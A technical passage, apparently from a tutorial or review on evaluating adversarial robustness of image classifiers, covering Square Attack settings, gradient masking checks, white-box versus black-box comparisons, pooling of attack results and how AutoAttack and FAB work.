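| Square | One for all channels | Vertical stripes | 129 | 18 |
| Rectangle | One per channel | Vertical stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | One per channel | Uniform random | 91 | 26 |
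| Square | One per channel | Horizontal stripes | 83 | 18 |
| Square | One per channel | Vertical stripes | 73 | 11 |

Grouping the pixels makes the largest difference. Changing a square instead of the same number of scattered pixels reduces the average number of queries from 401 to 153 when every value has its own sign, and from 339 to 73 with one sign per channel. The shape matters much less, since random rectangles need only 20 more queries than squares. The stripes mainly help with easy images, where they cut the median from 26 to 11.

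The study used only one undefended network, so it shows how to break weak models quickly. Someone measuring robust accuracy also needs to know which version breaks the most images on a strong model. For the l2 attack, the versions did differ in failure rate. Giving each pixel its own sign raised the failure rate from 0.7% to 3.3% and the average number of queries from 616 to 1,050, while the choice of starting pattern hardly mattered.

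### Query counts on undefended ImageNet models

The closest competitor in the original l∞ experiments was SignHunter, which estimates the signs of the gradient by flipping the perturbation over sections of the image. These results also use ε = 0.05 and 1,000 images, with a limit of 10,000 queries. The failure rate is the share of correctly classified images that the model still classifies correctly after the attack.

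| Network | Attack | Failure rate | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Square Attack | 0.3% | 197 | 24 |
| | SignHunter | 1.0% | 471 | 95 |
| ResNet-50 | Square Attack | 0.0% | 73 | 11 |
| | SignHunter | 0.1% | 129 | 39 |
| VGG-16 | Square Attack | 0.0% | 31 | 1 |
| | SignHunter | 0.3% | 95 | 43 |

Square Attack needs 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries on average. On VGG-16 the median is a single query, so the starting stripes alone fooled the model on at least half of the images. Wang repeated the Square Attack runs and got similar averages of 217, 78 and 31 queries.

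These figures depend heavily on a large perturbation limit. An ε of 0.05 is 12.75/255, more than three times the usual 4/255 for ImageNet. At 4/255, the average number of queries on ResNet-50 rises from 73 to 652, and the failure rate on Inception v3 rises from 0.3% to 5.4%.

Average query counts can also mislead when two attacks have different failure rates, because the averages count only successful attacks. Under the l2 limit on Inception v3, Square Attack averaged 1,100 queries and SimBA, another black-box attack, averaged 651. But SimBA failed on 35.5% of the images and Square Attack on 7.1%, so Square Attack's average included many harder images. On the images that both attacks and a third, Bandits, all broke, Square Attack averaged 352 queries and SimBA averaged 647.

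Errors in preprocessing can distort the comparison too. The released code for Bandits did not normalise the images when selecting those the model classified correctly. After Andriushchenko and colleagues corrected this, the l∞ failure rate of Bandits on VGG-16 fell from the published 8.4% to 2.0%.

### Settings to choose and report

A report of a Square Attack result needs to include at least the query limit, the starting fraction, the number of restarts and the seed, which fixes the random choices. It also needs to include the size schedule, because two programs with the same four settings can still run different attacks if their schedules differ.

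**Query limit.** If the schedule is rescaled to the query limit, stopping a long run halfway is not the same as setting a lower limit, as with Auto-PGD. Every image that survives uses the full limit. On the Mądry model, 53.10% of 10,000 images survived, so a limit of 5,000 queries meant more than 26 million runs of the model on those images alone. Hou and colleagues estimate that 5,000 queries take about as much computation as 2,500 steps of PGD. Running Square Attack only on images that the gradient attacks failed to break therefore saves a great deal of time.

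On the undefended ResNet-50, Andriushchenko and colleagues tried ten values of the starting fraction p, from 0.0125 to 0.4. The attack broke every image at each value, with an average below 140 queries, so it is fairly insensitive to this setting on an easy model. They used 0.05 for ImageNet and mostly 0.3 for CIFAR-10 and MNIST, and AutoAttack uses 0.8. Trying two or three values is worthwhile on a robust model, where small differences affect which images survive.

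Changing the schedule seems to help little. Wang tested two other lists of halvings. One was slower on all three networks, and the other reduced the average on ResNet-50 from 78 to 74 but raised it on Inception v3 from 218 to 236. Changing several squares at once was even worse, and with 16 squares per step the average on ResNet-50 rose to 194.

Square Attack's random search keeps only changes that lower the margin, so it can get stuck at an image where no single square lowers it further. Restarting the attack may avoid this. On one defended CIFAR-10 model, Croce and Hein measured 20.44% robust accuracy with one run of 5,000 queries, but 8.0% on a subset of 500 images with ten restarts and a limit of 10,000. In Torchattacks, the query limit applies to each restart, so ten restarts at 5,000 allow up to 50,000 queries per image. A report should give both the number of restarts and the query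 limit per restart.

**Seed.** The seed has little effect in most published tests. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran the l∞ attack ten times on ResNet-50, and the average number of queries had a standard deviation of 2. On an adversarially trained MNIST model, the standard deviation of robust accuracy was 0.1 percentage points under the l∞ limit but 1.4 under the l2 limit. A one-point difference between two models after single l2 runs is therefore weak evidence that one is more robust.

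The code in Torchattacks has three details that can affect a repeat run:

- The default seed is 0, and the code resets it for every batch. Running the attack again on the same batches gives the same result, so a second run adds nothing unless the evaluator changes the seed. Restarts within one call do use new random numbers.
- In the l∞ version, every image in a batch gets the same square and signs at each step. Changing the batch size can therefore change the result, even with the same seed.
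- The random position never reaches the last row or column. On CIFAR-10, 63 of the 1,024 pixels keep their starting stripes throughout the l∞ attack. This probably matters little, but it differs from the published algorithm.

Andriushchenko and colleagues found the margin loss inefficient for targeted attacks, probably because the highest-scoring non-target class keeps changing and successive squares undo each other's effects. They used cross-entropy on the target class instead, but Torchattacks uses the margin loss unless the user changes it. Even with cross-entropy, targeted attacks on Inception v3 took 4,584 queries on average, compared with 197 for untargeted ones. The untargeted attack is therefore the sensible default for measuring robust accuracy.

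The evaluator can check convergence as with Auto-PGD, by comparing complete runs at 5,000 and 10,000 queries and then repeating the longer run with a few different seeds.

### Networks without ordinary convolutions

The argument for using squares is based on filters that cover solid patches. Andriushchenko and colleagues also tested Square Attack on three networks with dilated convolutions, whose filters skip pixels between the ones they read. The attack broke every correctly classified image, and the average number of queries ranged from 48 to 86 across the networks, so it doesn't seem to depend on solid filters.

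Vision transformers are a harder test because they divide an image into patches and combine information across them with attention, instead of relying mainly on convolutions. *Superpixel Attack* (Oe, Yamamura and colleagues, 2025) ran five black-box attacks on 19 ImageNet models, most of them trained for robustness, at ε = 4/255. The success rates include images that the model misclassified before the attack, so a high rate may reflect low clean accuracy. Subtracting the rate at 100 iterations from the rate at 1,000 removes these images and leaves the gain from the last 900 iterations.

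For Square Attack, this gain was 4.0 to 5.8 percentage points on seven transformers and 3.9 to 4.7 points on six ConvNeXt models, which are recent convolutional networks. The attack seems to make similar progress on both kinds of network. The evidence is indirect because it leaves out the images broken in the first 100 iterations and because two of the transformers have convolutional first layers. Transformers also cut the image into square patches, which may be another reason square changes work on them.

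### Superpixel Attack and other searches

Superpixel Attack replaces the squares with superpixels, which are groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. It starts with a perturbation of +ε everywhere and tries flipping the whole image to −ε. It then divides the image into at most 4 superpixels and tries flipping each one in each colour channel, in random order, keeping every flip that does not lower the attack's loss. After trying each superpixel once per channel, it divides the image into at most 16, then 64, and so on. Square Attack may instead return to one area repeatedly and miss another.

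Oe and colleagues used 5,000 images and one random seed. These are some of their success rates after 1,000 iterations:

| Model | Square Attack | SignHunter | Parsimonious attack | Superpixel Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, undefended | 84.64% | 80.80% | 72.04% | 87.28% |
| ResNet-50 (Wong) | 56.62% | 52.46% | 56.62% | 59.96% |
| XCiT-S12 | 36.48% | 33.74% | 37.44% | 39.66% |
| ViT-B | 30.38% | 28.76% | 31.02% | 32.56% |
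| Swin-L | 27.44% | 25.86% | 28.18% | 29.90% |

Superpixel Attack was the strongest on all 19 models, ahead of Square Attack by 1.8 to 3.7 points, 2.6 on average. It differs from Square Attack in both its regions and its search order, so this comparison cannot show how much the superpixels contribute. In a separate experiment with the search method held fixed, compact regions of uniform colour worked best, which suggests that superpixels help.

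The results for the older attacks weaken some of the original claims for Square Attack. The Parsimonious attack, which flips squares on a fixed grid and then refines the grid, beat Square Attack on 16 of the 19 models, though always by less than a point. Square Attack's random positions therefore have no clear advantage on robust models. But on the undefended ResNet-50, Square Attack was more than 12 points ahead.

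SignHunter was stronger than Square Attack on all 19 models after 100 iterations and weaker on all 19 after 1,000. Andriushchenko and colleagues found Square Attack ahead even below 200 queries, but they tested undefended networks with a larger ε of 0.05. A ranking of black-box attacks therefore needs to include the query limit and ε. Superpixel Attack's lead over Square Attack also shrank on 17 of the 19 models between 100 and 1,000 iterations, so it may be smaller still at the 5,000 queries that AutoAttack allows.

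## Comparing white-box and black-box results to find failed attacks

An attacker who has the model's weights can do everything a black-box attacker can, including running Square Attack. The best white-box attack must therefore break at least as many images as the best black-box attack. If Square Attack breaks an image that Auto-PGD missed, Auto-PGD's search failed on that image.

A few misses, such as targeted Auto-PGD's 24 on the Mądry CIFAR-10 model, are normal. Hundreds of misses suggest gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but following the gradients does not find them.

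This comparison is only useful if the white-box attack is reasonably strong. Square Attack with 5,000 queries may beat a single FGSM step even on a model with good gradients. Comparing the attacks image by image also helps, as it does with FGSM and PGD. If two attacks each leave 50% accuracy but leave only 40% when their results are pooled, each has missed 10% of the images that were tested and that the other attack fooled.

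### How gradients mislead an attack

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* distinguishes gradient masking that a network learns during training from masking caused by a defence's design. Catastrophic overfitting is a limited case of learned masking, because it makes FGSM's single step fail but not PGD. The paper calls masking caused by a defence's design "obfuscated gradients" and describes three causes.

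Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because some part of the model is not differentiable or is numerically unstable. Suppose a model rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before its first layer, so that 100 becomes 96. Raising the value by one level doesn't change the rounded value, so the derivative is zero and FGSM leaves the value at 100. Raising it by 8 levels gives 108, which rounds to 112. Square Attack tries changes of exactly this size, so it can still change the first layer's input.

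A published defence called thermometer encoding works in a similar way. It replaces each colour value with a list of zeros and ones, so with ten levels a value of 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Without adversarial training, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0% at a limit of 0.031 once the attack used an approximate gradient. (The very large logits that round cross-entropy gradients to zero are an unintended form of shattering.)

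Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a defence repeats a computation many times, feeding each output into the next round. Backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of all the rounds. If each of 50 rounds shrinks the gradient to a tenth, it ends at 10⁻⁵⁰ of its original size, which usually rounds to zero in 32-bit floating point. If each round makes the gradient ten times larger, it overflows.

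Random gradients come from models that add noise or transform the image at random. One backward pass gives the gradient for only one random draw, so an attack has to average gradients over many draws.

*Auto-ART* describes another problem, imbalanced gradients, which it credits to Guo and colleagues. A margin loss is the difference between two logits, and if one logit's gradient is much larger than the other's, it can push the attack in a poor direction. *Auto-ART* reports that an attack that handles the two terms separately beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models, so even a standard set of attacks can miss this kind of masking.

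Obfuscated gradients were common among early defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences from one 2018 conference and found that seven relied on them. Attacks designed for each defence broke six of these completely and one partly. The other two were forms of adversarial training, and their robustness claims held up.

### The usual order

Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ordinary adversarial training as a baseline for their own method. At 8/255, stronger white-box attacks left lower accuracy, as they should:

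| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 85.04% |
| FGSM | 56.96% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 49.12% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 47.51% |
| AutoAttack | 44.28% |

Accuracy also tended to fall as they increased PGD from 1 to 200 iterations. Of the four attacks in AutoAttack, Square Attack left the highest accuracy. The two forms of Auto-PGD and FAB all did better. (FAB is a white-box attack that uses the gradients of the logits to look for the smallest change that alters the label.)

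Croce and Hein give results for each of the four attacks on 28 CIFAR-10 models under l∞ limits. On 18 of the models, accuracy under Square Attack was between 6 and 11 percentage points higher than under targeted Auto-PGD. The first two rows of this table are typical. The limit is 8/255, except for the Xiao model, where it is 0.031.

| Model | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
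|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice | 57.00% | 53.43% | 53.83% | 61.37% | 53.42% |
| Wong | 45.90% | 43.22% | 43.74% | 53.32% | 43.21% |
| Zhang and Wang | 64.42% | 37.29% | 38.48% | 59.12% | 36.64% |
| Kim and Wang | 56.64% | 35.93% | 35.41% | 61.30% | 34.22% |
| Chan | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| Xiao | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

A gap much wider than usual also suggested that a model's claimed robustness was too high. On eight models, robust accuracy was more than 20 points higher under Square Attack than under targeted Auto-PGD, and each model's robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 15 to 40 points below the claimed figure. These defences could resist random search, and often weaker gradient attacks, without being robust.

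### A clear reversal

The Xiao model is the only one of the 28 on which Square Attack beat targeted Auto-PGD. In certain layers, it keeps only the k largest activations (the values passed on to the next layer) and sets the rest to zero. If k = 1 and the two activations are 5.0 and 4.9, the layer passes on only the first, so the gradient describes only that one. If the second then rises by 0.2, it replaces the first and the output jumps, but the gradient doesn't reflect this jump.

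The original paper claimed 52.4% robust accuracy. Robust accuracy was 79.28% under FAB, the same as the clean accuracy, so FAB broke no images. It was 32.34% under targeted Auto-PGD and 20.44% under Square Attack. Square Attack therefore broke at least 1,190 test images, out of 10,000, that targeted Auto-PGD missed.

The gradients were still somewhat useful. Pooling all four attacks reduced accuracy to 18.50%, and since FAB contributed nothing, the two forms of Auto-PGD must have broken 194 images that Square Attack missed. The pooled figure was still far too high an estimate of robustness, since ten restarts of Square Attack reduced the same model's accuracy to 8.0% on a subset of images.

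### Catching a bad loss function

Square Attack is also a useful check on the loss. On nine of the 28 CIFAR-10 models, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy overestimated robust accuracy by more than 10 points compared with all four attacks together. Square Attack found a lower robust accuracy than Auto-PGD on seven of those nine models and on none of the other 19.

This check failed to flag two models, which shows its limits. On the Kim and Wang model, the cross-entropy attack left accuracy at 56.64% and Square Attack left it at 61.30%. The order and the size of the gap were both normal, but the pooled accuracy was 34.22%, so both attacks were failing, Square Attack slightly more.

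Changing the loss put Auto-PGD ahead of Square Attack on six of the seven flagged models, all except the Xiao model. On the Zhang and Wang model, for example, Square Attack was about 5 points ahead of Auto-PGD with cross-entropy but almost 22 points behind Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss. When Square Attack beats Auto-PGD, it makes sense to try a different loss first, because that takes much less work than designing a new attack.

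### Masked models on MNIST

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested Square Attack on models for which PGD was already known to give misleading results. One was Mądry's MNIST network. They attacked it under l2 limits, although it was trained to resist l∞ changes. An l2 limit of 2.5 is enough to turn six black pixels white. Square Attack and the other black-box attacks in this table had 10,000 queries per image.

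| Attack | l2 limit 2.0 | l2 limit 2.5 | l2 limit 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, one run | 79.6% | 69.2% | 57.6% |
| PGD, 10 restarts | 67.4% | 51.3% | 29.8% |
| PGD, 100 restarts | 59.8% | 36.0% | 12.7% |
| SignHunter | 95.9% | 94.9% | 93.8% |
| SimBA | 87.6% | 75.8% | 58.1% |
| Bandits | 80.1% | 32.4% | 12.5% |
| Square Attack, one run | 16.7% | 2.4% | 0.6% |

The PGD results alone are reason for doubt, because at a limit of 2.5 accuracy was still falling steeply between 10 and 100 restarts. But someone who compared one PGD run with SignHunter or SimBA would have found the white-box attack stronger, as usual, and might have trusted the 69.2% figure.

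SignHunter fails here because its l2 version changes every pixel by the same amount, ε/√d for an image with d pixels. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so at ε = 2.5 each pixel changes by only 2.5/28, or about 0.09, and the network was trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 in every pixel at once. The black-box attack in such a comparison must therefore be able to make the kind of change the model is weak against.

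Andriushchenko and colleagues also attacked two l∞ defences that penalise logits during training. Logit squeezing penalises large logits, and clean logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of pairs of unmodified images. An earlier evaluation had broken both defences but needed up to 10,000 restarts of PGD. Square Attack used a single run of up to 20,000 queries. In this table, "many restarts" means 10,000 on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10.

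| Defence | ε | PGD, one run | PGD, many restarts | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing, MNIST | 0.3 | 70.6% | 5.0% | 2.6% |
| Clean logit pairing, MNIST | 0.3 | 62.4% | 4.1% | 6.1% |
| Logit squeezing, CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 27.0% | 1.7% | 7.2% |
| Clean logit pairing, CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

With enough restarts, PGD beat Square Attack on three of the four models. The gradients were unhelpful from most starting points but worked from a few. Square Attack needs far less computation, however. If each PGD run takes 100 steps, 10,000 restarts on an image that survives them all require a million gradients, about a hundred times the computation of Square Attack's 20,000 queries.

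### When Square Attack wins against a good defence

If a black-box attack lowers a model's accuracy further than a gradient attack does, the gradient attack missed adversarial examples, but the defence may still be sound. In Croce and Hein's tests on nine MNIST models at an l∞ limit of 0.3, Square Attack was the strongest single attack on eight, by 0.6 to 5.6 percentage points, and tied on the ninth at 0.00% robust accuracy.

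For one of these models, a certificate proves that at least 93.32% of the test images are robust, so the defence works. Accuracy was 94.88% under the best gradient attack, 93.97% under Square Attack and 93.96% under all four attacks together. True robust accuracy therefore lies between 93.32% and 93.96%, and the best gradient attack overestimated it by at most 1.6 points.

One model's accuracy fell to 0.00% under both targeted Auto-PGD and Square Attack, so its defence had failed completely, although its paper had claimed 64.25%. Which attack lowers accuracy more is evidence about the attacks, but only pooled accuracy measures how well the defence holds up.

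More computation can also narrow a small gap between black-box and white-box results. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran Square Attack with 50 restarts on Mądry's MNIST model under the l∞ limit and measured 88.25% robust accuracy, compared with 88.13% for the best published white-box attack.

### How little a failed black-box attack proves

Black-box attacks can fail on models that white-box attacks break easily. The Chan model in the earlier table kept 71.43% accuracy under Square Attack but only 0.53% under targeted Auto-PGD.

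Transfer attacks are often weaker still. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, ran them on adversarially trained ImageNet models at 4/255. They report success rates, so higher figures mean stronger attacks. These are the results for three networks that had ordinary adversarial training:

| Attack | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | WideResNet-50-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 50.53% | 43.84% | 42.87% |
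| Square Attack | 20.58% | 16.05% | 15.09% |
| SignFlip, which sees only the label | 4.60% | 4.29% | 3.79% |
| Strongest of ten transfer attacks | 2.27% | 2.92% | 2.78% |
| Weakest of ten transfer attacks | 0.86% | 1.02% | 0.93% |

Each of the ten transfer attacks succeeded on at most 3% of the images, while AutoAttack succeeded on more than 40%. A badly broken white-box attack that succeeded on only 5% would still outperform all ten, so comparing it with them would not reveal the problem.

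The main problem was that the transfer attacks built their examples on substitute models without adversarial training. Such examples work well on similar networks, and one attack, LGV, succeeded on about 90% of images against an undefended ResNet-50. When Djilani and colleagues switched to robust substitutes, success rates against robust targets rose by more than 6 points on average. On Swin-L, a large transformer, one attack improved from 0.53% to 8.16% and another from 1.26% to 12.55%, both still below AutoAttack's 25.98%. Robust substitutes made the attacks weaker against an undefended target, so the substitute should be trained similarly to the model under test.

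Models can also rank differently under transfer attacks than under AutoAttack. One defence, which combined a robust network with an ordinary one, ranked second of the nine models in robustness to AutoAttack, but several transfer attacks succeeded more often against it than against models with plain adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues suggest this was because its ordinary network resembled the substitute models.

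### Checks for masked gradients

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists five warning signs, which are the first five symptoms in this table. The last two follow from the restart experiments above and from the discussion of random gradients.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM breaks more images than PGD | A bad step size, or PGD is stuck at a local peak | Run Auto-PGD with several restarts |
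| Square Attack or a transfer attack breaks many images that Auto-PGD missed | An unsuitable loss or masked gradients | Switch to targeted DLR, then count gradient entries that are exactly zero |
| Accuracy stays above zero at a very large ε | The attack is not receiving a usable gradient | Try the grey-image test described below |
| Trying 100,000 random changes finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed | Gradients that are close to useless | Look for rounding and other steps without a derivative, and run Square Attack |
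| Accuracy stays level or rises as ε grows | Steps that are too small or too large for the new limit | Retune the step and reuse the successes from smaller limits |
| Each set of restarts lowers accuracy by several more points | Many local peaks in the loss | Add restarts until accuracy settles, and run Square Attack |
| The same image gives different gradients on repeated passes | Randomness in the model | Average the gradient over many passes |

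The test with a large ε has a known answer. At an l∞ limit of 128/255, an attacker can turn any photograph into the same plain grey image. A deterministic model gives that image a single label, which is correct for a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test set, so the true robust accuracy of any such model cannot exceed 10% at this limit. If an attack leaves measured accuracy at 30%, it has failed on at least a fifth of the test images, and the evaluator can prove this by submitting one grey image. At 255/255, true robust accuracy should be zero, as with the ballot classifiers.

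Running a white-box attack for more iterations is a weaker check than comparing it with a black-box attack, because accuracy also stops falling when the attack gets stuck on a poor solution, as it would if all the gradients were zero.

### A defence that passed the checks

Gonçalves and colleagues applied three of these checks to their own defence, a small module that rescales a network's internal activations. Accuracy fell as they added PGD iterations and as they raised ε from 2/255 to 64/255, and Square Attack was weaker than the white-box attacks in AutoAttack. They took this as evidence that the module does not rely on obfuscated gradients.

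Their main results suggest that PGD was still misleading. These are the figures for the ResNet-18 with and without the module:

| Attack | Without module | With module | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 100 steps | 47.51% | 57.01% | 9.50 points |
| C&W, 30 steps | 48.19% | 52.33% | 4.14 points |
| AutoAttack | 44.28% | 47.28% | 3.00 points |

More than two thirds of the apparent gain disappears under AutoAttack. Carlini and Wagner's attack (C&W) is slightly weaker than PGD on the plain network but almost 5 points stronger on the network with the module, even though it takes fewer steps. This could mean cross-entropy is a poor loss for the modified network. The module still seems to help, but the AutoAttack row is a much better measure of how much.

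### Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a more obvious case of masking. Its classifier picks a class at random using its own predicted probabilities, or occasionally gives every class an equal chance. It gets a reward of 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise, and training makes rewarded choices more likely.

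On CIFAR-10, this raised a six-layer network's accuracy under PGD from 5% to 56%, while clean accuracy fell by only 2 to 3 points. But adversarial examples built on conventionally trained networks still fooled the new classifiers, which shows that PGD had become worse at finding adversarial examples that still existed. The 56% figure therefore reflects PGD's failure more than the model's robustness, and a fairer figure would require pooling the results of PGD and the transfer attack.

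Zou and colleagues attribute PGD's failure to gradients that are smaller and change direction erratically. The erratic direction is a convincing explanation, but the smaller size is less convincing because a small gradient does not weaken standard PGD unless it rounds to zero.

They also combined reinforcement learning with adversarial training, which left 36.27% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, compared with 24.87% for adversarial training alone. They report that the combination also did better under AutoAttack, transfer attacks and query-based attacks. Those results are much better evidence of real robustness than the PGD result. The size of the lead under a gradient attack may still be inflated, because this kind of training is known to disrupt gradients.

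### Kernel machines and SPSA

Masking is worth checking for whenever a model looks surprisingly robust. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, report that kernel machines kept up to 40 points more accuracy than neural networks on tasks with several classes, when neither had adversarial training. A kernel machine scores a new image x by its similarity to each training image:

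f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

The weights αᵢ come from training, and K measures the similarity between x and xᵢ. A common choice for K is the Gaussian kernel, K(x, xᵢ) = exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖₂² / 2σ²), where σ sets the width. The kernel's value and derivative shrink very quickly with distance, so a kernel that is too narrow could cause vanishing gradients.

Yadav and colleagues used Auto-PGD as their white-box attack and added a black-box attack called SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) to check for masking. SPSA picks a random pattern Δ of +1s and −1s, runs the model on two nearby images and estimates the gradient as

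ĝ = Δ · ( L(x + cΔ) − L(x − cΔ) ) / 2c

where L is the loss and c is a small distance. Averaging over many patterns improves the estimate. Because SPSA measures the change in the loss over a distance, it can detect a slope across the small flat steps that rounding creates. In the earlier rounding example, a c of 8 levels would work and a c of 1 level would usually see nothing.

SPSA still estimates a gradient, though, and Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that masking can defeat black-box attacks of this kind as well. For example, a very narrow Gaussian kernel has a value of about 10⁻²² at a distance of 10σ. If every score is that small, cross-entropy stays almost exactly constant, and rounding erases the difference between the two values SPSA compares. Backpropagation might still return the correct signs. Square Attack would be a better check here because it can compare the scores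 directly, without estimating a slope.

### Does TRADES mask gradients?

TRADES is a widely used form of adversarial training that adds a penalty, with weight β, for differences between the model's predictions on a clean image and on an adversarial one. *Auto-ART* lists gradient masking under TRADES as a known problem, citing a 2025 conference paper by Li and colleagues. It reports that they found masking only with certain combinations of β, batch size and learning rate.

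Published results on TRADES models fit this narrower claim. Croce and Hein tested the original CIFAR-10 model and measured robust accuracy of 55.28% with cross-entropy, 53.10% with targeted DLR, 59.43% with Square Attack and 53.08% with all four attacks. These results are in the usual order, with a gap of normal size. For a TRADES-trained ResNet-18, Gonçalves and colleagues measured 50.48% under 100-step PGD and 46.98% under AutoAttack. This 3.5-point gap is close to the 3.2-point gap for their network with ordinary adversarial training.

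*Auto-ART* also includes an automatic test for masking, based on the first-order stationarity condition (FOSC). Under an l∞ limit, and ignoring the valid pixel range, the condition measures

c(x′) = ε Σᵢ |gᵢ| − Σᵢ gᵢ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)

where g is the gradient at the attack's final image x′. The value is zero when every colour value has already moved as far as it can in the direction that raises the loss. A large value means that the attack stopped too early or is not making progress. But a gradient of exactly zero also gives c = 0, so a completely masked model can look like a perfectly converged attack unless the evaluator counts the zeros separately.

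*Auto-ART* reports that masking was present in 92% of the configurations its screening flagged. This figure measures false alarms, not how many masked models the screening missed. Masking under TRADES seems to depend on the training settings, so finding none in one TRADES network does not rule it out in another trained with a different β or batch size.

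## Combining attacks and reporting robust accuracy

Any single attack can miss adversarial examples, so evaluators run several and combine the results for each image. An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly before any attack and every attack fails on it.

### Pooling the results for ten images

Suppose a model classifies nine of ten test images correctly, and we then run three attacks on all of them. In this table, ✓ means a correct label and ✗ means a wrong one.

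| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 90% |
| Auto-PGD | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 60% |
| FAB | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 70% |
| Square Attack | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 70% |
| Pooled | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 40% |

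The model classifies only images 6 to 9 correctly under all three attacks, so the pooled robust accuracy is 40%. Averaging the three accuracies would give 67%, and reporting only the accuracy under the strongest attack would give 60%. Both figures are too high, because an attacker can use a different attack on each image.

If x′ᵢₐ is the image that attack a produces from test image xᵢ, the pooled figure is

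R_pool = (1/n) Σᵢ min over a of 1[C(x′ᵢₐ) = yᵢ]

where the unchanged image also counts as one of the attempts. The evaluator has to save the outcome for every image, because the totals are not enough to calculate this. In the example, the attacks broke three, two and two images. The same totals would give a pooled accuracy of 60% if the attacks overlapped as much as possible, and 20% if they did not overlap at all.

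The attacks must all target the same saved network and use the same norm and ε, except that successes at a smaller ε also count. Adding an attack never raises the pooled robust accuracy. On a deterministic model, it also doesn't add false positives the way repeated statistical tests do, because each success comes with an image that proves it. A comparison between two models is fair only if both were tested with the same attacks.

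### A defence that lost 40 points

A CIFAR-10 model by Wang and Zhang shows how much the choice of attacks can matter. Its clean accuracy is 92.82%, and its creators reported 66.9% robust accuracy at 8/255. Croce and Hein measured these figures on all 10,000 test images:

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 69.62% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 29.73% |
| FAB, targeted | 29.10% |
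| Square Attack | 66.77% |
| All four, pooled | 26.93% |

The first attack, which uses gradients, and the last, which is black-box, both missed adversarial examples for about 40% of the test images. Running only those two would therefore have given little evidence for the published figure, even though their results roughly agreed with it and with each other.

Targeted Auto-PGD and FAB also left the model with similar accuracies, but they did not break exactly the same images. The other attacks broke 280 images that targeted Auto-PGD missed and 217 that FAB missed. Pooling the attacks therefore gave a robust accuracy 2.17 points lower than the best single attack did.

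### AutoAttack

AutoAttack is a fixed pool of four attacks that Croce and Hein put together so that evaluators would not have to tune anything. The standard version runs them in this order:

1. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, for 100 iterations from one starting point.
2. Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, for 100 iterations towards each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.
3. Targeted FAB, for 100 iterations towards each of the same number of classes.
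4. Square Attack, with one run of 5,000 queries.

To run AutoAttack, the evaluator supplies the model, the images, the norm and ε. All other settings stay the same for every model, so nobody can weaken the test by choosing a bad step size, and research groups can compare their results. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, not as the strongest possible attack.

### How FAB works

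FAB (fast adaptive boundary attack) looks for the misclassified image nearest to the original, whereas the other three attacks search for a misclassified image inside the ε-ball. AutoAttack counts FAB's result as a success only if its distance from the original is at most ε.

For a target class t, let m(x) = z_y − z_t, the amount by which the correct logit exceeds the target's. Let g be the gradient of m. The boundary between the two classes lies where m is zero. If m changes linearly, as FGSM assumes of the loss, the smallest l∞ change that reaches the boundary moves every colour value by

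m(x) / Σᵢ |gᵢ|

against the sign of its derivative. If m is 3 and the absolute derivatives add up to 100, the predicted distance is 0.03, or 7.65 levels, which is just inside a limit of 8. Under an l2 limit, the predicted distance is m(x)/‖g‖₂.

The real boundary curves, so the first step rarely lands exactly on it. FAB recomputes the gradient and steps again, pulling each new point towards the original image to keep the search close to it. When a step crosses the boundary, FAB saves the new image if it is the closest so far, moves part of the way back towards the original and continues from there.

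Multiplying all the logits by 100 multiplies both m and g by 100, which leaves FAB's step unchanged. FAB therefore reduced accuracy to 40.73% on the Atzmon model, where large logits had caused attacks using the cross-entropy loss to fail. FAB still needs informative gradients, as its failure on the Xiao model showed.

The untargeted version of FAB needs a gradient for every class at every iteration, or ten on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on ImageNet. The targeted version needs only the gradient of the difference between two logits. In Croce and Hein's tests, it also reduced accuracy more than the untargeted version on 29 of 32 CIFAR-10 models, but it was weaker on eight of nine MNIST models.

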